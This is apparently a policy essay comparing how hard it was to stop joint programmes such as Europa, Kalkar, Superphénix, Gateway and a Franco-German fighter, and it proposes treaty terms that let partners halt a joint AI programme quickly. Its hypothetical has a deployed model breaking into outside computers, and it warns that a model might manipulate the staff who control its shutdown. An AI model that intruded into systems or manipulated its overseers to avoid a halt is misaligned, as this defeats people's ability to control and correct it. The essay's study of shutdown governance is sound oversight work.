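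The trend in costs might explain the votes. The estimate for the collider had grown from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion, whereas President Clinton had chosen a smaller, cheaper design for the station less than a week before the vote. The size of the budgets doesn't explain the votes, since the station cost more than three times as much per year as the collider. Neither project had produced any science, but NASA had spent roughly $10 billion on the station, about five times what the government had spent on the collider, and some members may have found that harder to write off.

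Spending in members' districts probably mattered as well. The station brought large NASA contracts to California, Alabama, Florida and Texas, and smaller ones to many other states. About 25 states had competed to host the collider, and most of them lost interest after the government chose Texas in 1988. By 1993 Texas had also lost two powerful advocates in Washington, because President George H. W. Bush had left office and Senator Lloyd Bentsen had moved to the Treasury.

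The two votes weren't independent, either. A member who wanted to look tough on spending could vote to end one project and spare the other. The collider's weakness may therefore have helped the station survive, which makes the comparison less informative than it first appears.

The votes in other years are better evidence of how much the partners helped the station survive. The House had kept the station by 67 votes in 1991 and by 56 in 1992, before the majority fell to a single vote. The same three partners belonged to the programme throughout, but their membership did not prevent its support from collapsing. In 1994, after the United States had invited Russia to join, the House kept the station by 123 votes. Russia's involvement gave the station a new purpose: keeping Russian rocket engineers in peaceful work and improving relations after the Cold War. But by then the station also had its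 cheaper design, and the cancellation of the collider had given budget cutters a victory to show their voters.

When a project survives by one vote, anything that won over even one member was decisive. Foreign partners probably saved the space station in 1993, and so did jobs in Houston. But the partners' decisive effect on that vote does not show that partners always have a large effect.

### Gateway

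In 2026 NASA ended work on another space station, Gateway, despite having partners. It was to orbit the Moon, with equipment from ESA and the Japanese and Canadian space agencies. The White House proposed cancelling it in 2025, but Congress provided more money. On 24 March 2026 NASA announced that it was "pausing" the project, which The Space Review's *After Gateway* describes as effectively a cancellation. The partner agencies had together invested several billion dollars in equipment, yet they learned of the decision at the same time as the public.

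NASA evidently expected its partners to accept this. The Atlantic Council's *Repurposing NASA’s Gateway partnerships in the face of ‘Ignition’* observes that allies have consistently adjusted their plans to American priorities, but warns that poor coordination could now damage American leadership in space, partly because China is building partnerships for its own lunar station. The reputational cost that Broniatowski and colleagues describe is therefore real, but it was too small or too distant to stop NASA.

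This matters for an American-led AI project because foreign money doesn't protect a programme from its leader unless the foreign partners also have votes or another leader to turn to. The Space Review suggests that the abandoned partners form a lunar consortium of middle powers, much like the Blueprint's proposal for AI.

### Europa

Europa was a rocket that seven countries tried to build together in the 1960s. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, while Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands supplied other equipment and Australia provided the launch site. The British stage had begun as Blue Streak, a missile that Britain cancelled in April 1960 and then offered to its neighbours to get some value from the money it had spent. Joint development kept Blue Streak going for more than a decade after Britain cancelled the missile, as the lock-in claim would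 predict.

The partners soon wanted to stop paying. The first cost estimate was about $196 million, but by 1966 they were negotiating a ceiling of $626 million. Britain threatened to leave, and the others persuaded it to stay by cutting its share from 39% to 27%. In 1968 Britain announced that it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments.

Europa never put a satellite into orbit. After a launch from French Guiana failed in November 1971, West Germany lost confidence in the programme. The members cancelled it in April 1973, seven years after Britain first tried to leave.

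European governments started again almost immediately. In July 1973 they agreed to build Ariane, with France leading the project and paying most of the cost, and it became one of the world's most successful rockets. The governments had been able to cancel a particular rocket, but they still wanted one. If an AI programme followed the same path, the partners would withdraw a bad model and put its staff and money into the next one. That would help if the problem was the model, but it would achieve very little if the danger came from the whole line of development.

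### Four breeder reactors

Fast breeder reactors allow a better comparison of joint and national programmes. These reactors can produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. Most designs are cooled by liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. Several countries built large prototypes in the 1970s and 1980s, some jointly and some alone, and the technology and the objections to it were much the same everywhere.

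West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands began building their reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, in 1973. West Germany paid 70% of the public contribution and the other two paid 15% each. In 1978 a minister in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia held up the next building permit. The federal parliament voted that December to let construction continue, but reserved the right to decide later whether the reactor could start.

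The builders finished the reactor in the mid-1980s, but the state government refused to license its operation. The federal government challenged the refusal and won in the constitutional court in 1990. By then, the owners and the federal research ministry no longer wanted to pay about DM 100 million a year to keep the unused reactor ready. The research minister gave up on the project in March 1991, after it had cost about DM 7 billion.

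EDF, the French state electricity company, owned 51% of France's Superphénix reactor, the Italian company ENEL owned 33%, and a consortium led by a German company owned the other 16%. The reactor first supplied electricity in 1986, but leaks and other faults kept it idle for long periods. In June 1992 the French prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, refused to let it restart without a new public inquiry. It restarted in 1994 and had its best year in 1996. In June 1997 a new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, whose coalition included the Greens, announced that it would close for good.

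Foreign partners owned almost half of the Superphénix reactor, but they could not veto the French government's decision to license or close it. EDF settled with them and took over the dismantling. France's national audit court put the total cost, including dismantling, at about 60 billion francs.

The United States and Japan developed breeder reactors without foreign partners and had at least as much trouble stopping them. President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee in 1977, but Congress kept funding it until 1983. The United States had by then spent about $1.7 billion on the project, and it never built the reactor. In Japan, a court annulled the permit for the Monju reactor in January 2003, seven years after a serious sodium leak. The Supreme Court restored the permit in 2005, and the government closed Monju in December 2016, having spent more than a trillion yen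 for less than a year of operation.

After the first serious attempt to stop each reactor, the national programmes lasted nearly seven years at Clinch River and nearly 14 at Monju, and the joint ones about five at Superphénix and 12 at Kalkar. Four cases can't prove that partners make no difference, and someone could reasonably choose other dates for the first serious attempt. But the slowest of the four to end was a national project, which we would not expect if joint ownership were the main reason for the delay. Governments that had promised cheap energy, and the industries that had invested in it, defended these reactors whether or not foreign partners were involved.

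### TSR-2 and the case for lock-in

A comparison of British aircraft programmes suggests that joint projects are harder to stop. In 1964, Labour ministers tried and failed to get out of Concorde, which Britain was developing with France and which was still more than four years from its first flight. Within six months of taking office, the same ministers cancelled three British military aircraft. One of them, the TSR-2 bomber, had already flown, and the government had spent well over £100 million on it.

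The same ministers made both decisions under the same budget pressure, so differences between governments can't explain the result. If sunk costs or the stage of the project had decided the outcome, TSR-2 should have been harder to stop. The comparison isn't perfect, because TSR-2 was a military aircraft rather than an airliner and ministers expected to buy an American bomber instead. Still, it is probably the strongest evidence that a joint agreement can prevent a government from cancelling a project it would otherwise have cancelled. The agreement was unusually severe, with unlimited cost-sharing and no way to withdraw.

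### The European combat aircraft

The latest large joint programme to end is the fighter at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project to link aircraft, drones and sensors. French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The whole project was to cost about €100 billion. The fighter had many of the features that should produce lock-in, including three governments, large national companies, jobs in all three countries and great political prestige. It ended after only a small fraction of the €100 billion had been spent.

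In 2019 the French company Dassault and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, agreed that Dassault would lead work on the fighter and Airbus would lead work on drones and the "combat cloud", the network connecting everything. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* reports that they then argued over management, the division of work and intellectual property. Dassault's chief executive insisted on effective control of the fighter, while Airbus objected to losing influence over decisions. Their governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could land on an aircraft carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany needed neither.

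*Konec ogromnih načrtov Nemčije in Francije* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz first expressed doubts about the joint fighter in February 2026, while Paris and Madrid still wanted to continue. In March the governments appointed one French and one German mediator, who failed to find a compromise. Macron publicly denied in April that the project was dead, and Merz had promised earlier in the year to fight for joint projects "until the very last moment" (Daily Sabah, *France, Germany scrap joint fighter jet project amid industry dispute*). The two leaders met at a summit in Montenegro in early June and agreed that there was no prospect of ending the deadlock, according to two German officials cited in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026).

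People disagree about who was responsible. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, blamed the companies and said in November that the governments were not at fault. He added that the founders had paid too much attention to the project's "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts. The French presidency put some of the responsibility on Berlin, saying the Germans had decided that "it was not possible to put further pressure on the companies concerned" (Fox News, *Europe's $116B fighter jet 'failure' raises fresh doubts about ability to defend*, 2026). *The Death of FCAS*, published by The French Dispatch, a newsletter hostile to the decision, claims that Germany and Airbus had prepared the break while blaming France in public.

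The companies' disagreement was real, and it stopped the project because continuing required them to cooperate. Blaming them is also convenient for both governments, which could have put one company clearly in charge or agreed on common requirements. The existing contracts were due to end in 2026 anyway (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*), so the governments could stop by declining to sign the next contract, without breaking an agreement to build the aircraft.

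Suppliers did lobby, but for something slightly different from what the lock-in argument predicts. Sprenger reports that within days of the announcement, Airbus and seven other companies called on the German government to keep paying for a new fighter, and warned that a funding gap would cause an "irreversible" loss of expertise. They wanted to keep the money and the engineers, but not necessarily the partnership with France. Dassault had long maintained that it could build a fighter alone. Suppliers will defend a joint programme only as long as they prefer it to the project that would replace it.

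The French Dispatch puts the total commitment at about €3.4 billion, with €155 million for a first research phase and €3.2 billion for a second. Föderl-Schmid, in *Wie der gescheiterte Kampfjet ausgeschlachtet wird*, counts €3.2 billion invested by the two countries and their main companies. Either figure is less than 4% of the planned cost, and no demonstrator had flown. Föderl-Schmid reports that the former partners are now arguing about who may use the results of their joint work.

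Macron confirmed in July that work on the joint aircraft and its engine had stopped but that other parts of the project, including the combat cloud, would continue. Rinke reports that officials had wanted to keep the FCAS name for these parts so that Macron wouldn't have to declare the whole project dead. Anyone counting cancellations from official lists of programmes could therefore miss this one.

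By December 2026 the three countries were making separate plans. France plans to field its own fighter from 2040, reusing work from the joint project (UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure*). Pistorius expects Germany to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or back a new project led by Airbus. The Airbus-led aircraft would not be ready until the early 2040s, but joining the existing programme could delay that fighter for all the partners (AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026)).

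Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace con* (2026) describes a report by German officials that favours a new project, because the existing partners have already divided up the work and German companies would be last in line. The article also reports that Spain is waiting for Germany's decision, because the Spanish aircraft industry depends heavily on Airbus. Spain, the smallest partner, now has no fighter project and little influence over the next one.

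### How long it took to stop them

The table lists these joint programmes. The costs are not adjusted for inflation and cover different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| Programme and partners | First serious attempt to stop | Final stop | Who forced it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europa: Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands, Australia | 1966, by Britain | April 1973 | West Germany, after Britain had stopped adding money | Ceiling of $626 million agreed in 1966 |
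| Kalkar: West Germany, Belgium, Netherlands | 1978, by a state minister | March 1991 | The state, by refusing a licence, then owners who stopped paying | About DM 7 billion |
| Superphénix: French, Italian and other European power companies | June 1992, by the French prime minister | June 1997 | A new French government | About 60 billion francs, including dismantling |
| Gateway: United States, ESA, Japan, Canada | 2025, by the White House | March 2026 | NASA | Several billion dollars for the foreign partners alone |
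| Combat aircraft: France, Germany, Spain | February 2026, when Merz voiced doubts | June 2026 | Dassault and Airbus, who could not agree, and governments that gave up | €3.2 billion to €3.4 billion |

Stopping a programme took between four months and 12 years from the first serious attempt, with a median of five years. These figures exclude programmes that survived every attempt, such as Concorde, so the typical delay for all joint programmes is probably longer. They also depend on the starting date chosen. For example, the companies had quarrelled over the fighter for years before Merz said anything.

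Most of these programmes ended because someone withheld something they needed to continue, such as a licence, the next payment or a signature on a new contract. With Gateway, the leading partner decided for everyone. None ended because all the partners voted to stop. This pattern fits the arithmetic of the voting rules, in which a halt was far more likely when consent was required to continue than when it was required to stop. It also helps explain why Concorde continued, since neither government could stop the work by withholding its consent.

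How far a programme had progressed also mattered. The fighter programme ended before an aircraft had flown, with a few per cent of its budget spent, whereas Kalkar ended after it was built. The European Future AI Initiative is at an even earlier stage than the fighter was when it ended. Nothing in this record suggests that its founders would find it hard to abandon now, and the fighter's history suggests that they may end it without meaning to.

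### How far this carries to AI

An AI programme should be easier to stop than these projects in some respects. Kalkar's owners could do almost nothing with a reactor that wasn't allowed to start, whereas the partners in a halted AI programme could reuse its chips. Models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months. If partners argued over one model for as long as French governments argued over Superphénix, the model would be obsolete long before they finished. Lock-in to a particular model should therefore be weak unless users have built critical work around it, but partners could still find it hard to give up the programme that keeps producing new models, as Europe did with its ambition to have a rocket.

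But delay is much more dangerous with AI. Kalkar had no nuclear fuel while governments and courts argued about it, and Superphénix was shut down for much of its dispute. While the reactors were idle, the arguments wasted money but didn't expose anyone to an operating reactor. A deployed AI model keeps running during a dispute unless the rules require it to be paused.

A slow decision to halt a dangerous model also gives people more time to copy it. Suppose that each day the model stays online, there is a 1% chance that somebody steals or secretly saves its weights. If the partners take a day to agree on a halt, the chance that someone has taken a copy is 1%. If they take 30 days, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If they take four months, the shortest interval in the table, it is about 70%. The 1% figure is invented, but any steady daily risk accumulates in the same way, and a later halt can't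 recover a copy that has already been taken.

Cancellations may be the wrong comparison for an emergency. Operators of a nuclear reactor can shut it down within seconds without asking the owners, even if the owners will spend ten years arguing about closing it permanently. Joint ownership need not slow an emergency halt if one control room has the authority to act. Joint ownership becomes a problem when each partner runs its own copy. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, Air France grounded its aircraft at once, but British Airways kept flying its own for most of the next three weeks, a delay that could be far too long with a dangerous AI model.

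Cancelling a joint AI programme could also leave more developers than before. France and Germany ended their joint fighter programme and may now pay for two separate ones. Former partners in an AI programme could start their own even more easily, because each could leave with trained staff and perhaps a complete copy of the weights, and a court order over intellectual property would not remove what they had learned. This might not matter if the programme was cancelled to save money, but if the purpose was to stop anybody from building a dangerous system, the partners could end up racing one another to build it.

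The most important difference may be that many of these programmes were failing. Europa never reached orbit, the combat aircraft never flew, and Superphénix spent years out of order. Governments had little to lose by ending them except pride and money already spent. An AI system that worked badly would be similarly easy to give up. A system that did valuable work every day but also showed signs of serious danger would be harder to give up, and none of the cancelled rockets and reactors was quite like that.

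## Writing terms that keep the programme stoppable

The hardest model to give up would be one that did valuable work while showing signs of danger, so founders should agree on how to stop such a model before they have one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why people usually act too late. They can control a technology in its early years but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and argue that people who cite the dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his work. His proposed remedies included keeping several technical options open, limiting how entrenched a technology becomes, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones.

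Founders can agree on all of these remedies, including who may switch a model off and who will pay, without predicting what will go wrong with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as the requirements for control. A founding agreement can provide the legal authority and much of the administrative capacity while nobody yet has much to lose, but it can't guarantee political support when the model has to be switched off.

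A hypothetical programme, with assumed figures here and below, illustrates what each term would do. Five partners plan to spend €10 billion over five years in equal shares, so each pays €400 million a year. The programme spends €1.2 billion a year on computing capacity and €0.8 billion on staff, buildings and everything else. Halfway through the third year, the safety staff discover that a model already in use in all five countries has been breaking into outside computers. By then the programme has spent €5 billion, and each partner's share of the remaining cost is €1 billion.

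### Paying in stages

The partners could limit their initial commitment to the first year's €2 billion. They would owe nothing for the next stage until an independent reviewer had reported on safety and four of the five partners had voted to begin it. Promising the full €10 billion at the start would commit governments to paying for work they could not yet judge. With staged funding, any two partners who lost confidence could end the programme by voting against the next stage.

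A model can become dangerous between the annual funding stages that treasuries prefer. Hastings-Woodhouse would place checkpoints before training begins, after the first main phase of training, before staff start using the model internally, and whenever developers want to give it access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, a supermajority of a board would have to approve the next step. A joint programme could combine these checkpoints with an annual funding vote.

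Staging adds some delay, and contractors will charge more if they can't count on the next stage. Staging also fails if managers sign a five-year order in the first year, because the partners will then owe the money however they vote. The agreement should therefore forbid contracts that create debts beyond the current stage, apart from closing costs the partners have already set aside money to pay. The reviews may also become a formality, particularly if everyone knows that a negative report would put 2,000 people out of work. Publishing the reviewer's report before the vote would make it harder to ignore.

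### A sunset clause, and what happened at Intelsat

The sunset clause would end the programme after five years unless four partners voted to renew it. The vote would make the partners decide whether they still want the programme at all, since the annual reviews only cover whether the next stage is safe enough. Without a renewal vote, a programme can continue because no government wants to be the first to suggest ending it. The drawback is that good staff will look for other jobs in the final year because they won't know whether the programme will be renewed.

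Intelsat, the shared satellite network, is the best precedent for rewriting a joint project's terms on a schedule. Its founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). They based their contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million. If the project needed more, any member could refuse to pay its share of the extra, and the others could take over that share and the votes that came with it. The members had to hold a special conference before total contributions could pass $300 million.

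The founders also set a timetable for replacing these terms. The committee that ran Intelsat had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the members would try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970. The committee reported on time, and the conference opened in February 1969. According to Forethought, the negotiators then needed two more conferences, a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, and a working group that met throughout 1970. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late.

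Delay suited the United States because the interim terms gave it most of the votes and put an American company, COMSAT, in charge of managing the satellites. American negotiators had wanted these terms to last as long as possible, and they stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones. The promise to renegotiate still worked, as the United States eventually accepted a smaller vote and COMSAT gave up the management by 1979.

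Intelsat had a target date, which is much weaker than a sunset clause. But a sunset clause would have shut down a satellite network that had carried the moon landing only months earlier, so the members would almost certainly have extended the deadline. A freeze that kept the existing satellites working but stopped anyone from ordering new ones might have been more credible. Partners in an AI programme who missed a renewal deadline could likewise keep running approved models but start no new training. Everyone who wanted the next model would then have a reason to agree. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, sets no consequence for missing its deadline for permanent terms.

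### An order that takes effect within hours

In the third-year incident, the partners can't wait for the next funding vote. Their agreement could include a clause like this:

> The safety director may order an immediate halt to any training run or deployed model. The director must send the evidence to all partners within seven days. The partners must review the order within 30 days. The order remains in force unless four partners vote to lift it.

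This removes the need for governments to agree before anyone acts. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further for training runs and let any member of the technical staff have one stopped immediately. A designated senior colleague would carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model while on duty so that the model could not manipulate them. The person who raised the alarm might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and the government within several more hours. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

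The partners also need to hear about the halt quickly. In 1959 the United States set up the CRITIC system to send urgent intelligence to its leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in the system's first year, the time a message took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills to deliver a message in under ten minutes. A joint programme could run similar drills with five capitals.

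An employee who secretly worked for a rival could abuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of sabotage and would limit it by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Mistakes are also likely, so for a deployed model the partners may want a second person to confirm the order. The clause fails if the director depends on ministers for reappointment, so the post needs the same protections as an independent regulator.

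A shutdown order also has to reach the machines. For security, Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the data centres disconnected from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch. National leaders could then use MacAskill's kill switches only through a trusted person on site.

### Leaving with a known bill

A partner that leaves would give four months' notice and owe 12 months of contributions from the date of that notice, or €400 million in the example. That would cover its share for a year. After that, the other four would each have to pay €500 million a year instead of €400 million to continue at the same pace. Capping the payment removes the threat of unlimited damages, but the remaining partners bear more risk. It also doesn't help a government that can't replace the system, as the exit calculation showed.

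Drafters should include a withdrawal clause, because partners may not be able to leave without one. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Another rule lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all agree. Finke (2026) quotes both rules in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

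Intelsat's members could leave with three months' notice. They had to pay what they already owed, plus an agreed sum for the future costs of contracts signed before they gave notice. If the two sides failed to agree on that sum within three months, the committee set it. The bill therefore had no fixed limit, and the members who would have to cover any shortfall could decide its size. A fixed cap is better for a worried partner because the partner knows the price before it votes.

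Intelsat's members could also transfer their share to another country, even one outside the organisation, if the committee approved. A similar term in an AI programme would let a partner leave cheaply without reducing the programme's budget. But an enthusiastic government would then replace a sceptical one, making a later vote to stop the programme less likely.

### Orders that pause when the work pauses

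The programme would buy its computing capacity on one-year contracts and keep the right to resell what it didn't need. Under each contract, a safety halt would suspend the duty to buy for up to nine months and move the end date back by the length of the suspension. During the halt, the programme would pay a standby fee of 25% of the normal price, and the supplier could rent the machines to others. In a six-month halt, the programme would pay its suppliers €150 million instead of €600 million, so the cost of idle machines would give ministers less reason to resist the halt.

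Suppliers will want to be paid for the risk of a halt. Suppose they expect a 10% chance each year of a six-month halt, which would lose them 75% of their income for those six months. Their expected loss is 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 3.75% of the annual price. With a margin for uncertainty, they might charge 5% more, or €60 million a year. They could charge less if they were confident of finding other customers.

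This clause could be abused by declaring a safety halt to get out of a bad deal. To prevent this, only the safety director's order should trigger the suspension, and suppliers should be able to ask an independent expert to check that the reason is genuine. Some suppliers may refuse these terms, although SpaceX's 90-day notice clause with Anthropic suggests others might accept them.

Suspension can also delay a restart, because a supplier that has rented the machines to another customer may not be able to return them on the day the halt ends. The contract could require the supplier to return them within 30 days, but the other customer would then pay less for a rental that could be interrupted.

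### Money for closing down

Before work begins, each partner would pay €100 million into a wind-down fund held by an outside trustee. Of the €500 million total, €300 million would pay suppliers a termination fee equal to the cost of three months of computing. The other €200 million would cover redundancy payments, secure storage or destruction of the weights, and help for users who had to move to another system. If the programme finished normally, the partners would get back any money left in the fund.

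Nuclear regulators require something similar because a closed power station has no income to pay for its dismantling. American reactor owners usually build up the money in separate trust funds. In an AI programme, the fund would remove a budgetary bias towards continuing. Without it, ministers could continue with money they had already planned to spend, but they would have to ask parliament for new money to cancel, and that spending would produce no visible benefit.

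The fund ties up money that the programme could have spent on chips. At 3% interest, each partner would give up about €16 million over five years. The fund could also prove too small. In the early 2020s, British taxpayers had to add more than £10 billion to the fund for decommissioning eight nuclear power stations, partly because the expected cost had risen. The trustee should recalculate the bill every year, and managers should have no power to use the fund for cost overruns.

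### Fallbacks that people have tested

Before any partner used the model for a critical service, the terms would require that service to switch to its fallback in a timed trial, and to repeat the trial every six months. Governments would then find it easier to accept a halt, because they would know their hospitals could manage without the model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that developers include emergency response plans in their safety case before deployment, just as American nuclear operators need emergency plans to get a licence.

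Even if the trials and spare systems cost each partner €10 million a year, the main difficulty would be enforcement, because nobody will want to cut off a hospital for missing a trial. Publishing the trial results might be a better sanction, since few health ministers would want theirs to be the only country known to lack a working fallback. The access guarantee would also need its exception for safety halts, so that services that failed to prepare couldn't use it to keep the model running.

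### Starting again

Partners will resist a halt if they can't see how it could end. Finke's paper is relevant, although it covers a different situation, a treaty among the NATO countries and China that would limit the computing power used for training. He asks what should have to happen before the members raise the limit. He looked at earlier treaties on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely.

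Finke judges each type of condition by four criteria, which he ranks in this order of importance: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves to governments), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it), and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully).

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
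|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

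These are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. For example, he rates precedent as low in his text but medium in his table for a treaty with no condition.

Some of the conditions make little sense for a single halted programme. A model that is switched off causes no incidents, so the partners would meet the incident condition automatically. If they also counted incidents involving other models, someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause one deliberately, as Finke warns. Creating a global project wouldn't help much, because the halted programme is already a joint one. Finke points out that even a global project would need its own rules for starting and ending restrictions.

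A fixed time limit is the easiest condition to apply to a halt, but it can expire before the developers have repaired the model. They might also spend the halt preparing a much larger training run.

Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only type that Finke rates high for accuracy. But a test that looks convincing can miss a serious fault. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A restart test for the five-partner programme should therefore include outside testers with a strong incentive to break the model.

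Hastings-Woodhouse would require a full safety case before training resumed, but she doubts that anyone now knows enough to produce a watertight one for a very advanced model. If she is right, this condition could turn an emergency pause into an indefinite one. That may be the correct result, but the partners should agree in advance what happens if nobody can meet the condition.

Finke recommends combining several types in his treaty. A new organisation would spend up to five years working out conditions for safe development. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. He would prefer governments to approve the conditions because the organisation alone might make them too strict or too lax.

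The five partners could use a faster version. A panel of outside experts would have 60 days to propose restart conditions that dealt with the cause of the incident, and the partners would vote on them. A restart would then need three votes if the panel confirmed that the developers had met the conditions, and four if it had not. If the model was still off after nine months, the programme would end and the trustee would release the wind-down fund.

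If the halted programme lapses, its model stays off, whereas if Finke's treaty lapses, countries are free to develop more powerful AI. Finke's default protects countries from a permanent restriction they no longer support. But when a model has already broken into other computers, the developers should have to show that it is fit to run again.

### The incident in year three

The five partners would have far fewer options under an agreement like the Concorde treaty. That treaty, published by the UK Government, had no exit clause and required "every effort" to carry out the programme. A minister told Parliament that it didn't specify when changes would count as a redesign (Hansard, 1973). Another minister confirmed that it didn't cover what would happen if one partner carried on alone (Hansard, 1974). In the example, a partner that left would therefore not know whether the others could keep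 using the model it had helped to build.

Suppose the Concorde-style programme has also signed fixed computing contracts for all five years. A halt needs the consent of every government, and they take four months to agree, which is as fast as any of the joint programmes compared earlier. The table compares this with the terms set out above. All the costs are assumed and are counted from the day of the incident, and they include money that partners have paid in but the programme has not yet spent.

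| Question | Terms like Concorde's | Terms above |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order the halt? | All five governments together | The safety director |
| How long does it take? | Four months, or indefinitely if one partner refuses | Two hours |
| What does each partner pay for a six-month halt, apart from the remaining work? | €200 million | €110 million |
| What does each pay if they cancel? | €693 million | €265 million |
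| What does a partner pay to leave alone? | €1 billion in damages | €400 million |

Under terms like Concorde's, each partner would spend €133 million while the governments negotiated, €520 million on the remaining 26 months of computing contracts, and €40 million on closing costs. Renting out the computing capacity for half its price would cut the total from €693 million to €433 million. If one government refused to stop, the others would each have to spend another €1 billion, and more if costs rose.

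Under the terms above, staff and other running costs would come to about €67 million a month during the halt, and standby fees would add €25 million. Nine months would cost €825 million, or €165 million for each partner. Each partner's €100 million share of the wind-down fund would bring its total to €265 million. The programme would have €1 billion left from the year-three stage, so no government would have to ask its parliament for more money.

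Most of the saving comes from the purchase contracts. If the Concorde-style programme had the same one-year contracts and termination fee, cancelling after four months would cost each partner only about €233 million. The treaty terms matter more for speed, because they would stop the model within hours instead of leaving it running for four months, and no single government could keep it running.

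### Investors, rivals and bargaining

The main objection to these terms is that nobody will invest in a programme that is so easy to stop. Even if nothing goes wrong, the terms would cost each partner about €126 million over five years, or about 6% of its €2 billion contribution: €60 million in higher computing prices, €50 million for fallbacks and €16 million in lost interest. On these figures, the terms would save money overall only if the chance of having to cancel around the middle of the programme was at least about one in four. Partners who think cancellation is less likely would need to value the faster halt for its own sake.

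Intelsat offers limited evidence that letting members leave easily need not deter investors. Its members could leave at short notice and refuse to pay extra, yet the network reached global coverage within five years. COMSAT raised $200 million from its share sale, and investors wanted more shares than it was selling. But the United States had the money and technology to build the system alone, so it didn't depend on its partners' promises. Five equal partners would depend on one another much more.

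Short computing contracts also give up an advantage governments have over private companies. MacAskill suggests that governments could commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, which would reduce uncertainty for the chips' designer, Nvidia, and their manufacturer, TSMC. The partners could compromise by signing longer contracts for standard chips that other customers would want, and keeping contracts short for specialised equipment. The wind-down fund and standby fees would also reassure suppliers, who would know in advance how much they would receive after a halt.

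It is harder to prevent a partner from using safety concerns as a bargaining tool, for example to win more work for its companies. Such a partner couldn't keep a halt in force alone, because the other four could vote to lift it. It would need one ally before the panel confirmed that the developers had met the restart conditions, and two afterwards. Requiring the director to share the evidence within seven days should also make a false safety claim harder to sustain. But two partners acting together could still block the next funding stage to win concessions. Requiring three partners to block it would reduce this risk, but two governments with a genuine safety concern would then be unable to stop the funding.

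Competition with rivals is the remaining conflict, because the partners' promises to each other would not slow a competitor. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A nine-month halt would use up a lead of that size.

Finke's treaty would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty getting close to building frontier AI. The five partners could agree to end a halt if a rival was about to overtake them. But a rival's progress wouldn't make their own model safer, and the exception would apply just when the pressure to take risks was greatest. Governments have also disagreed about what such clauses allow, and many don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Partners who would halt only if their rivals did too need a separate agreement with those rivals.
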